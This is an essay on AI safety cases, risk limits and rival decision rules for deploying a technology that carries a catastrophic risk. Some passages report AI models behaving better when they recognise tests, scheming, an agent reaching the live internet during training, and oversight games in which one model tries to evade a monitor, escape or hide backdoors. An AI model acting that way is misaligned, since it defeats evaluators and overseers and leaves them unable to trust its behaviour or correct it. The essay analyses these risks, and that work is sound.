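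Sometimes we know enough about a system to infer how it will behave in conditions we haven't tested. An engineer who sees a bridge hold twice its maximum load can infer that it will hold an ordinary one, and LA-602 could put an upper limit on how readily nitrogen fuses. Software rarely allows this kind of inference, because one odd combination of inputs can cause a failure when more extreme inputs cause none. A mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

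A developer's good track record is limited evidence that its next product will be safe. If its last *n* products all met the standard and we know nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra even though it came from the same company within weeks of the earlier model's release.

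### How AI tests break the rule

The rule of three assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones. Even in 1993, the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict the difference. AI models can be at least as sensitive to their surroundings. Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's own hacking test but a failure rate of 29.2% in the AI Security Institute's test. OpenAI could not have predicted that rate from its own test, however many clean runs it had collected.

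The sample is even less representative when someone is trying to misuse the model. A criminal searches for a request that works, and once he has found it, he can use it every time. A failure rate of one in a million on ordinary requests therefore offers little protection if he can search through millions of requests or work out which ones are likely to succeed.

The runs may also share causes of failure. Suppose a developer's 1,000 runs are 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in the same scenario. The developer then has only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Failures can cluster after release too. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an average failure rate per agent would not have indicated that hundreds of agents would act together.

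An AI model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. If it always behaves perfectly when it recognises a test, only the runs it doesn't recognise as tests are evidence of how it will behave in real use. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo Research's samples. If a model recognises half of its test runs, 1,000 clean runs count as only 500, and the upper bound on its failure rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

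That correction would be modest if models recognised tests at random. But the situations in which a model could do the most damage may also look the most like tests, because few people would really give it such an opportunity. The informative runs, in which the model doesn't recognise the test, might then include none of these situations. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has.

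There is evidence from 2025 that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports OpenAI and Apollo's findings on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. They found that it could reduce scheming (secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. But they also found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. OpenAI now advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

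Tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. One successful attack proves that a model can carry out that attack, whether or not the test was a fair sample. To conclude that a model is safe because tests found no danger, a developer also needs an argument that the tests represent what will happen after release.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is meant to supply the argument that connects evidence to a claim about safety. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not enable a novice to make a biological weapon, and cites the model's low score on a test of laboratory knowledge as evidence. The developer might argue that a novice would need this knowledge, that the test covers it, that the model performed as well as it could, and that nobody will later find a way to improve its performance. Any of these steps may be wrong, so the claim can be false even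 if the score is accurate.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for such documents. Typically, the developer would write the safety case, an independent reviewer would examine it, and a board or regulator would use it to decide. Everyone would presume the system unsafe until there was a convincing argument that it was safe. Unlike a report that the company has followed its own policy, a safety case would also have to justify the policy, for instance by explaining why a model below a certain capability threshold is safe enough to release.

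Developers also have to state in a safety case when it stops applying. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other tools, and has to write a new safety case once the model's abilities exceed that allowance.

The same example defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Buhl and colleagues offered this figure only as an illustration, but it shows how much a safety case might have to prove. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the risk is below this threshold from experience alone would take 30 million years of use without such an event. Nearly all of the assurance would therefore have to come from the argument, and even a small chance that the argument is flawed could matter more than the test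 scores.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. One published outline contains evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They also object that most proposals focus on the moment of release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and flying it without a crash is only part of the case. On this view, an AI developer should start its safety case before training and keep it up to date until it retires the model.

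Feakins and colleagues are right that good test results can't replace good design. But aircraft engineers know a great deal about how a design decision affects the chance of a crash, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Documenting every decision would make mistakes easier to find later, but it would not give developers a theory for predicting the effects of those decisions. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for systems whose behaviour is this uncertain.

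Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to stop looking for evidence once the argument seems good enough. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start, and that engineers already use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what the company wants to hear. An independent reviewer can reduce this danger, but only if the reviewer can see evidence that the developer left out.

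In September 2026, eight days after one of its agents reached the live internet during training, OpenAI set out new guidelines that applied the idea of a safety case to training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and developers reward the successful ones.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in complicated new ways.

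IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposed safety principles for training frontier AI. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time.

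An automatic pause is a real improvement, since in September the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm. The vetoes are harder to assess because the suggested reviewers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, all work for the company. They know more than outsiders but also have more to lose from a delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, so that safety would depend less on how the models behaved.

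### Acceptable to whom, and how often?

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI estimates the probability of several kinds of severe harm and deploys a model only if the residual risk is within "acceptable levels". But the framework's rules for accepting risk do not specify whether a probability of one in 100 or one in a million would be acceptable. Two reviewers could agree that the chance of disaster was one in 1,000 and still disagree about whether the framework allowed the release.

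A numerical limit would settle that disagreement, or at least make people have it when they choose the limit, before anyone knows which model will benefit. Bernoulli wanted the magistrates to fix a number for much the same reason. A limit would also make releases easier to compare. If one company accepts a risk of one in 1,000 and another accepts one in a million, the public ought to know, and they can't tell from phrases like "acceptable levels". The limit would have to specify a period as well as a probability, because a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year.

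The main objection to setting a numerical limit on risk is that nobody can measure the risk well enough. The committees that wrote the aviation industry's software guidelines considered numerical limits on software errors but rejected them because the available methods did not give results they could trust. They gave guidance on good practice instead. If a company may release its product only when the estimated risk is low enough, it also has a reason to choose favourable assumptions. Readers may remember "one in a million" and forget the doubts behind it, as they did with the 1975 reactor study.

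Littlewood and Strigini criticized the aviation compromise because, as they read it, the authorities still wanted a very low probability of failure but accepted a kind of evidence that could not establish it. That criticism seems fair. If nobody can show that a system meets a limit, that is a reason to restrict its use, and dropping the limit would hide that reason.

British nuclear guidelines offered a better compromise by not allowing anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands (coincidentally Buffon's limit), however good the evidence looked. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. An AI regulator could similarly cap how much a safety case may rely on a model's good behaviour, so that developers would have to make the rest of the case by limiting what the model can access.

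*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) raises an objection to risk limits in one country by modelling a race between a leading country and a follower. In the main example, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own programme safer but raises the risk to the world. The limit slows the leader when AI is already very capable, which lets the follower catch up, and Gan assumes that the follower learns less from its safety research than the leader does. The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the model shows only that this could happen. It is a better argument for an agreement between countries than for having no limits.

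Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and require adequate safeguards before a developer passes each threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal does not say who would enforce the limits, and that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published on its models' progress. A limit on ability is easier to apply than a limit on risk, since developers can measure ability at least roughly, but someone must still decide what makes the safeguards adequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could take up the question,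 though it would be judging the companies that founded it.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the physicist who worked on the collider risks, wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of highly advanced AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb. Tegmark has estimated the probability of losing control at more than 90% if there is a race to build such AI.

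*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Tegmark and a colleague, 2025) notes that regulators set numerical limits for aircraft and reactors. It takes a first step towards numbers for AI by studying whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones. In its experiments, a "Guard" played against a "Houdini" that tried to evade it, and the results gave each model a rating in each role.

The ratings work as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of 11. Engels and colleagues also used a general rating of each model's ability to work out how much better more capable models do in each role. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 general points above the first trusted Guard. Models of intermediate strength could help. The Guard would check a slightly stronger model, which would check a stronger one, and so on,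 but every check had to succeed.

| Game | The Guard's task | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a narrated simulation | 9.4% |

These results are a reason to doubt that weaker models can reliably supervise much stronger ones. But the games are far simpler than real oversight, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. The models only played the part of an escaping AI, and the flaws hidden in the games were often obvious to humans. Some of the detailed results are also more encouraging than the totals. More capable models were better at producing a working flaw but no better at hiding it. In the debate and escape games, greater ability helped the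 Guard but gave the Houdini almost no advantage.

The games measured how often oversight fails when a model is trying to evade it. To get from there to the Compton constant, one would also need the chance that a real model tries and the chance that a failure of oversight becomes irreversible:

P(loss of control) = P(tries) × P(oversight fails, if it tries) × P(irreversible, if oversight fails).

Suppose that the 48.3% failure rate in the debate game applied to real oversight, and that the other two probabilities were both 1%. Multiplying the three would give about one in 20,000, or 0.005%. With the 90.6% failure rate from the escape game and 50% for each of the others, the result would be about 23%. The second result is more than 4,000 times the first, mostly because of the two probabilities that the games did not measure. The safety factor in LA-602 also left part of the risk unmeasured.

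People don't agree on the probability of catastrophe, partly because they don't agree on what to estimate. They may mean the risk from one model or the whole industry, over the next year or the next century, and of a lasting loss of control or a temporary one. There are also no past cases to count, and the probability depends on what people do. A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Gan uses that figure and reports that it falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Both numbers are judgments, but the difference between them shows why an estimate means little unless readers know which policies it assumes.

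A company could still publish its estimate for each factor in the formula, with a range and its reasons. If it thinks the chance of losing control is far below Tegmark's 90%, outsiders could see whether this is because it expects its models not to try to escape control, its monitors to catch any attempt, or people to recover from a failure.

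## One deployment decision under rival decision rules

People who accept a developer's estimate of the risk can still disagree about whether to go ahead, because there are several rules for turning probabilities into decisions. Suppose a board is considering a new technology. Deploying it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and otherwise will save 1 million lives. Not deploying it changes nothing, so that option counts as zero.

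The numbers are invented, and a real board would never have such clean ones. They are useful because everyone starts from the same facts, so any remaining disagreement comes from the decision rules.

| Rule | Value of deploying, in lives | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +200,000 | Deploy |
| De minimis threshold of 1/10,000 | +1 million | Deploy |
| Maximin | −8 billion (worst outcome) | Refuse |
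| Risk-weighted expected utility, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | −600,000 | Refuse |
| Imprecise probability, from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | +992,000 to −7 million | Depends on the rule for ranges |

### Five calculations

The expected value of deploying is

0.9999 × 1,000,000 − 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 999,900 − 800,000 = 199,900,

so a board that goes by expected value deploys. By the formula Kaplan applied to trials, the break-even probability is about 1 in 8,000. That is closer than a gain of 200,000 lives might suggest, since the board should refuse if the risk is only 25% higher than its estimate.

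Philosophers usually state this rule in terms of utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing view of rational choice and lists four challenges to it: unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Counting every outcome in lives avoids comparing different goods, but the other three challenges arise here.

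A de minimis probability is one so small that a decision rule lets the decider treat it as zero. Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 or less, so a board that follows him leaves out the catastrophe and counts the full million lives. It would do the same if the catastrophe killed 8 trillion people.

Under maximin, the board compares only the worst outcomes. The worst outcome is 8 billion deaths if it deploys and zero if it refuses, so it refuses. It would refuse even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

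The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility for people who care about more than the average. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which the decider is sure to equal or beat. It then adds the improvement from that outcome to the next one up, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* is a function expressing the decider's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%. An even chance of saving either 9 or 11 lives is then worth 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5, so saving 10 for certain is better.

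Applied to the board's decision, this gives

−8,000,000,000 + 0.9999² × 8,001,000,000 ≈ −600,000.

Squaring 0.9999 gives about 0.9998, so the catastrophe counts as if it were twice as likely. The break-even probability falls to about 1 in 16,000.

An imprecise probability is a range of probabilities, used when the evidence does not support a single number. If the board can say only that the chance of catastrophe lies between one in a million and one in 1,000, the expected value of deploying is positive at the low end of the range and negative at the high end. The board then needs a further rule to decide whether to deploy.

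### Future people, dangerous delays and repetition

A catastrophe that kills everyone also prevents all future births. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) includes all future generations among the stakes of such choices. In the board's case, counting just 2 billion future people, about as many as are born in 15 years, is enough to make the expected loss slightly exceed the expected gain. If the board counts 100 billion, deploying has an expected value of about −9.8 million and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 108,000.

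The million people whom the technology saves would have descendants too, but the size of the population in a few centuries probably depends much less on whether they die now than on how many children people choose to have and how many people the planet can support. Extinction, by contrast, would reduce that population to zero. The million are one eight-thousandth of humanity, and counting future people would leave the break-even probability where it was only if saving them increased the number of future people by the same proportion.

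Refusing to deploy a technology may also be dangerous. Baum's example is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles last only five to ten years, so a war or pandemic that stopped the spraying would cause rapid warming when people were least able to cope with it. He thinks that, at worst, this could lead to human extinction. But without the spraying, global warming might eventually make much of the world's land too hot and humid at times for people to survive outdoors. Baum concludes that the decision depends partly on how bad things would be without the technology.

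Suppose refusing carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone, which deploying would remove. The expected value of refusing is then −400,000, which strengthens the case for deploying. On Buchak's theory, refusing is worth about −800,000 and deploying −600,000, so a cautious board that previously refused would now deploy. Maximin gives a tie because everyone might die either way. A board could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, but it would then deploy even if deploying had a 99% chance of killing everyone and refusing had a one in a billion chance.

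Finally, the board may face the same choice many times. The cumulative risk of *n* independent deployments, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

The cumulative risk of extinction is about 1% for 100 deployments and 9.5% for 1,000. A board that goes by expected value approves all 1,000, because each one is worthwhile if humanity has survived the earlier ones. The whole series has an expected gain of about 190 million lives and almost a one in ten chance of killing everyone. If a different board approves each deployment, it's possible that nobody considers whether a 9.5% risk is acceptable.

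The next table shows what each rule recommends when one feature of the case changes. For the imprecise probability, the table assumes that the board uses the lowest expected value in the range.

| Rule | Original case | 100 billion future people count | Refusing has a 1/20,000 risk | 100 deployments approved together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Deploy | Refuse | Deploy | Deploy |
| De minimis | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
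| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Tie | Refuse |
| Risk-weighted | Refuse | Refuse | Deploy | Refuse |
| Imprecise, lowest value | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

### Expected value and fanaticism

The main worry about expected value is what philosophers call fanaticism, where a large enough outcome can dominate a decision however improbable it is. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. The second has the higher expected value, at ten lives, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

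A board could run into the same problem with a technology that was certain to save a million lives. Suppose someone suggests that deploying it has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of destroying a future civilization of 10⁴⁰ people. The expected loss is 10 billion lives, so the board should refuse. If someone else then suggests that deploying it has twice that chance of saving the same civilization, the board should deploy it after all. Nobody could check either probability, but together they would determine the decision, and the million lives would barely affect it.

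Fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1%. Each exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for an immense time, and dies that night.

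Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if they accept every exchange. Someone who refuses one is timid, because at that point no increase in the payoff, however large, could make up for a tiny reduction in its probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C.

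Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has strange consequences. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but the new version, if switched on, has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. That seems clearly better. She repeats the offer, each time multiplying the number saved in a success by ten and reducing the number saved in a failure by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and saves nobody if it fails. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, although every change looked like a great improvement.

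The most natural reason to be timid is that value has an upper limit, so adding more good things to an outcome that is already good enough barely increases its value. But then the importance of helping people here could depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. If enough people had lived happily in distant galaxies long ago, total value might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions out of extreme poverty would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even less plausible, because additional bad lives don't seem to become less bad as their number grows.

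Recklessness has equally strange consequences. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each flip. Every possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expected prize, so the total is infinite. Hey and colleagues report that when Buffon had a child play 2,048 such games, the average prize was only about 5 écus.

Kosonen describes how someone who values the game at more than any finite prize would lose money. Suppose this person owns a ticket for a slightly better version of the game. Whatever he wins will be finite, so after playing he would pay $100 to exchange his prize for a new ordinary game. He foresees this and knows it would leave him worse off than keeping the better ticket, so he pays $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, even though he could have kept the ticket without paying anything.

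The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* that people may set formal decision theory aside when huge values make it give bad results, just as they managed without it for most of history. This advice is reasonable for someone whom the devil visits on her deathbed, but it is riskier for a board that can decide for itself when the theory has broken, because the board could set the calculation aside whenever it disliked the answer.

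A defender of expected value has a better reply, that the board's decision is very different from these puzzles. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is small, but people buy insurance against risks of about that size, and the 8 billion people at risk already exist. On this view, the calculation's failure at 1 in 10²¹ is no reason to reject it here. The worry returns once the board counts future generations, because their number could be large enough for almost any risk to outweigh a million lives.

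Some philosophers would let the board choose either option. Kosonen describes a proposal by Christian Tarsney that rules out an option only if another stochastically dominates it. One option dominates another if, for every possible result, it is at least as likely to do that well or better, and for some result it is more likely to. Deploying has a better chance of saving a million people, but refusing has a better chance of avoiding 8 billion deaths, so neither dominates. If it is uncertain enough how many people will live and die for other reasons, the option with the higher expected value does dominate. This happens less easily when its advantage depends on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome, so the proposal often, though not always, permits people to reject fanatical gambles.

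### Which risks may a board treat as zero?

De minimis rules are the most direct way to avoid fanaticism. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, points out that people who always maximize expected utility can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", and concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith (2014) gives a different argument, that rationality cannot require people to weigh every possible outcome with infinite precision because nobody can do it. He concludes that there must be some probability below which a person may ignore an outcome.

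Smith's point is a good defence of rounding in general, but it doesn't cover ignoring the 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. An engineer can measure a beam to the nearest millimetre because the remainder doesn't affect whether the beam will hold. Ignoring the chance of catastrophe raises the calculated value of deploying from 200,000 lives to a million. That leaves out an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which is four times the value of deploying when the risk is counted.

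A fixed threshold also produces sudden jumps. If the board counts 100 billion future people, deploying is worth a gain of a million lives at a risk of 1 in 10,000 but a loss of about 9.8 million at 1 in 9,999. Monton could correctly answer that every practical line, such as a speed limit or voting age, is somewhat arbitrary. But a driver just below the speed limit still has to take the possibility of a crash seriously.

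The result also depends on how the board divides up the danger. Suppose there are ten different ways in which the technology could kill everyone, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. A board that examines them separately ignores all ten, although the total risk is 1 in 5,000 and expected value would tell it to refuse. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which adds up the probability of every outcome at least as bad as the one in question before comparing it with the threshold. The ten dangers would then count. (Tail discounting also ignores the best outcomes if they are improbable enough, and uses the ignored outcomes only to break ties.)

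Adding up outcomes does not help when the danger is spread over many decisions. Driving once without a seatbelt is very unlikely to kill anyone, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends ignoring small probabilities, uses a figure of about 1 in 100 for the lifetime risk, which is far too high to ignore. The sensible reply is to apply the threshold to a whole policy, such as never wearing a seatbelt. The board would likewise have to judge all 100 deployments together. If 100 billion future people count, it would then find an expected loss of about 975 million lives and refuse, although it would approve every deployment if it judged them one at a time.

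That reply works well for one driver, who knows roughly how often she will drive. It is harder to say whether a company's next release belongs in a policy with only the company's other releases, with those of its whole industry, or with all the dangerous things humanity will do this century. Kosonen favours a wide view in at least one case. According to *Summary*, a forum post about her work, she argues that people who ignore small probabilities should still try to prevent extinction, because together they have a large enough chance of succeeding. If a board takes an equally wide view of the risks it adds to, very few of those risks will fall below the threshold.

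Treating the catastrophe as impossible affects other decisions too. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that someone who assigns a possibility zero probability will never bet on it. For a board, safeguards are a kind of bet on the catastrophe. A shutdown mechanism that halved the risk would save 400,000 lives in expectation, but a board that had set the risk to zero would see no reason to pay for it.

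Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, raises a problem that remains even if everyone agrees how improbable an outcome must be before it is ignored. In a lottery with a million different prizes, every outcome is improbable, but it would be silly to ignore them all. So the rule needs a way to tell which improbable outcomes to keep. Cibinel argues that any such method will either give fanatical results of its own or lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

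Martin Smith avoids some of these difficulties by not using a probability as the threshold. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2024) lets people ignore a risk if the event would be sufficiently abnormal given their evidence, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A lottery win doesn't need one, because some ticket had to win, but a reliable clock suddenly showing the wrong time does. Smith's later paper, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, makes clear that people may also choose to count risks they are allowed to ignore.

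On this view, the board could ignore a catastrophe that required several well-tested barriers to fail for no apparent reason, but not one that depended on a known random fault, even if its probability was far below 1 in 10,000. This fits the common reluctance to convict one of Nesson's 25 prisoners on statistics alone. But some of the worst technical surprises have been abnormal in Smith's sense. Castle Bravo's designers, for instance, needed an explanation for the size of the explosion.

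Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* faces a similar difficulty. It distinguishes known chances, such as those of a lottery, from small degrees of belief that reflect our uncertainty about how the world works, and allows only the latter to be rounded down. This is attractive when the belief is little more than a guess. But the probability that a safety argument is wrong is also a degree of belief about how the world works, and Ord and colleagues showed that it can make up nearly all of the risk.

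### How much should the worst outcome count?

Maximin ignores probability, which is why Gardiner restricted it. The unrestricted rule might not even require the board to refuse, since everyone could conceivably die whatever the board decides, and every option would then have an equally bad worst outcome.

Gardiner's conditions don't fit the original case well, because the board knows the probability and a million lives are a lot to give up. If the board knew only a range for the probability, that would be uncertain enough to meet Gardiner's condition, but the million lives would still be a strong reason not to use maximin. He also required the threat to be realistic, so the board would again have to decide which possibilities are too remote to count.

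Buchak's theory is more moderate, since the weight of the worst outcome still depends on its probability. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that an outcome's contribution also depends on the chance of getting something strictly better. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational, but Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail. Her basic idea is that two people can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, yet reasonably differ over how much to give up on average for protection against the worst.

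The board's difficulty is choosing the function *r*. Squaring the probability makes the calculation easy, but Buchak doesn't claim that everyone should do it. If the board raised *p* to the power of 1.2 instead of 2, it would deploy. At a power of 1.25, the value of deploying is almost exactly zero. A small difference in attitude to risk can therefore change the decision, which affects a million people or, much less probably, everyone.

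It is also unclear whose attitude should count, since the board is choosing for 8 billion people who disagree about risk. Buchak has suggested that when we don't know how someone feels about risk, we should choose for them as cautiously as is reasonable. That seems a good default for a doctor whose patient is unconscious, but it is less clearly right for a board, because the people who would die without the technology might want the board to take the chance.

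Risk-weighting doesn't prevent fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough outcome can still make up for any reduction in its weight, unless utility has a limit. Caution makes the problem slightly worse for catastrophes. When *r*(*p*) = *p*², a tiny probability of disaster counts about twice as much as it does under expected value, so an even smaller chance of a vast loss can determine the decision.

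### Deciding with a range

If the board can't narrow its probability range of one in a million to one in 1,000, the most cautious rule is to judge deployment by its lowest expected value, about −7 million, and refuse. A less cautious board could take a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected values, and would deploy only if it gave the highest at least 88% of the weight. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under some probability in the range, so the board could either deploy or refuse.

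The midpoint of the probability range can be calculated in two ways that both seem neutral but lead to opposite decisions. The ordinary average of one in a million and one in 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected value of −3 million. But people who deal with very small probabilities often think in powers of ten, and on that scale the midpoint is about 1 in 32,000, which gives an expected value of about +750,000.

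Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities for a claim. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 10% and 80%. A bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. As soon as she has decided, he offers another that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. But each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in her range, so a cautious rule lets her turn down both. Elga thinks no good rule for ranges can explain what is wrong with turning down both.

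A defender of ranges could answer that the woman should consider the two bets together, as she would if she knew both were coming. The more practical answer is that a precise number can misrepresent weak evidence. A board that has never seen the technology in use has no good reason to say 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 20,000, yet the choice between them could decide whether it deploys the technology.

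Elga's view allows people with the same evidence to assign different probabilities. One board member could put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, and both could be perfectly rational in his sense. The first would vote to deploy and the second to refuse. So even if Elga is right about individuals, the board may still have to decide using a range of probabilities.

### Where the rules agree

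No answer to the original case satisfies every rule, partly because the case was close. If the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 8,000, the board should refuse under every rule in the table, including the de minimis rule, since the risk is then above its threshold. If the probability is below 1 in 16,000, the board should deploy under every rule except maximin. A board that goes by expected value can also decide if its range lies entirely on one side of 1 in 8,000. Apart from maximin, the rules disagree only when the risk is between 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 8,000. That is a factor of two, whereas the board's range covers a factor of 1,000, so the board would usually do better to investigate the risk than to argue about its attitude to risk.

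Which people count matters much more. If 100 billion future people count, a board that uses expected value refuses at any risk above 1 in 108,000, and one that uses Buchak's theory with *p*² refuses above about 1 in 216,000. Buffon's de minimis rule looked harmless in the original case, but a board that follows it still accepts risks of up to 1 in 10,000, almost 11 times the limit under expected value.

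Sometimes a further option can bring the rules closer together. Suppose the board can wait while engineers install a safeguard that halves the risk to 1 in 20,000, and that 100,000 people die because of the delay. Deploying afterwards has an expected value of about 500,000 lives, compared with 200,000 for deploying now. On Buchak's theory it is worth about 100,000, compared with −600,000. So a board that wanted to deploy at once and one that wanted to refuse would both choose to wait and then deploy. (This is partly the option value of not having decided yet.)

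A board that follows Buffon would still deploy immediately, because it sees no danger for the safeguard to reduce. A board that follows maximin would still refuse, because the worst outcome is as bad as before. The board with a range of estimates would also refuse if it went by the lowest expected value, because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 leaves 1 in 2,000. The engineers could change its decision only by showing that even the highest credible estimate was below about 1 in 9,000.
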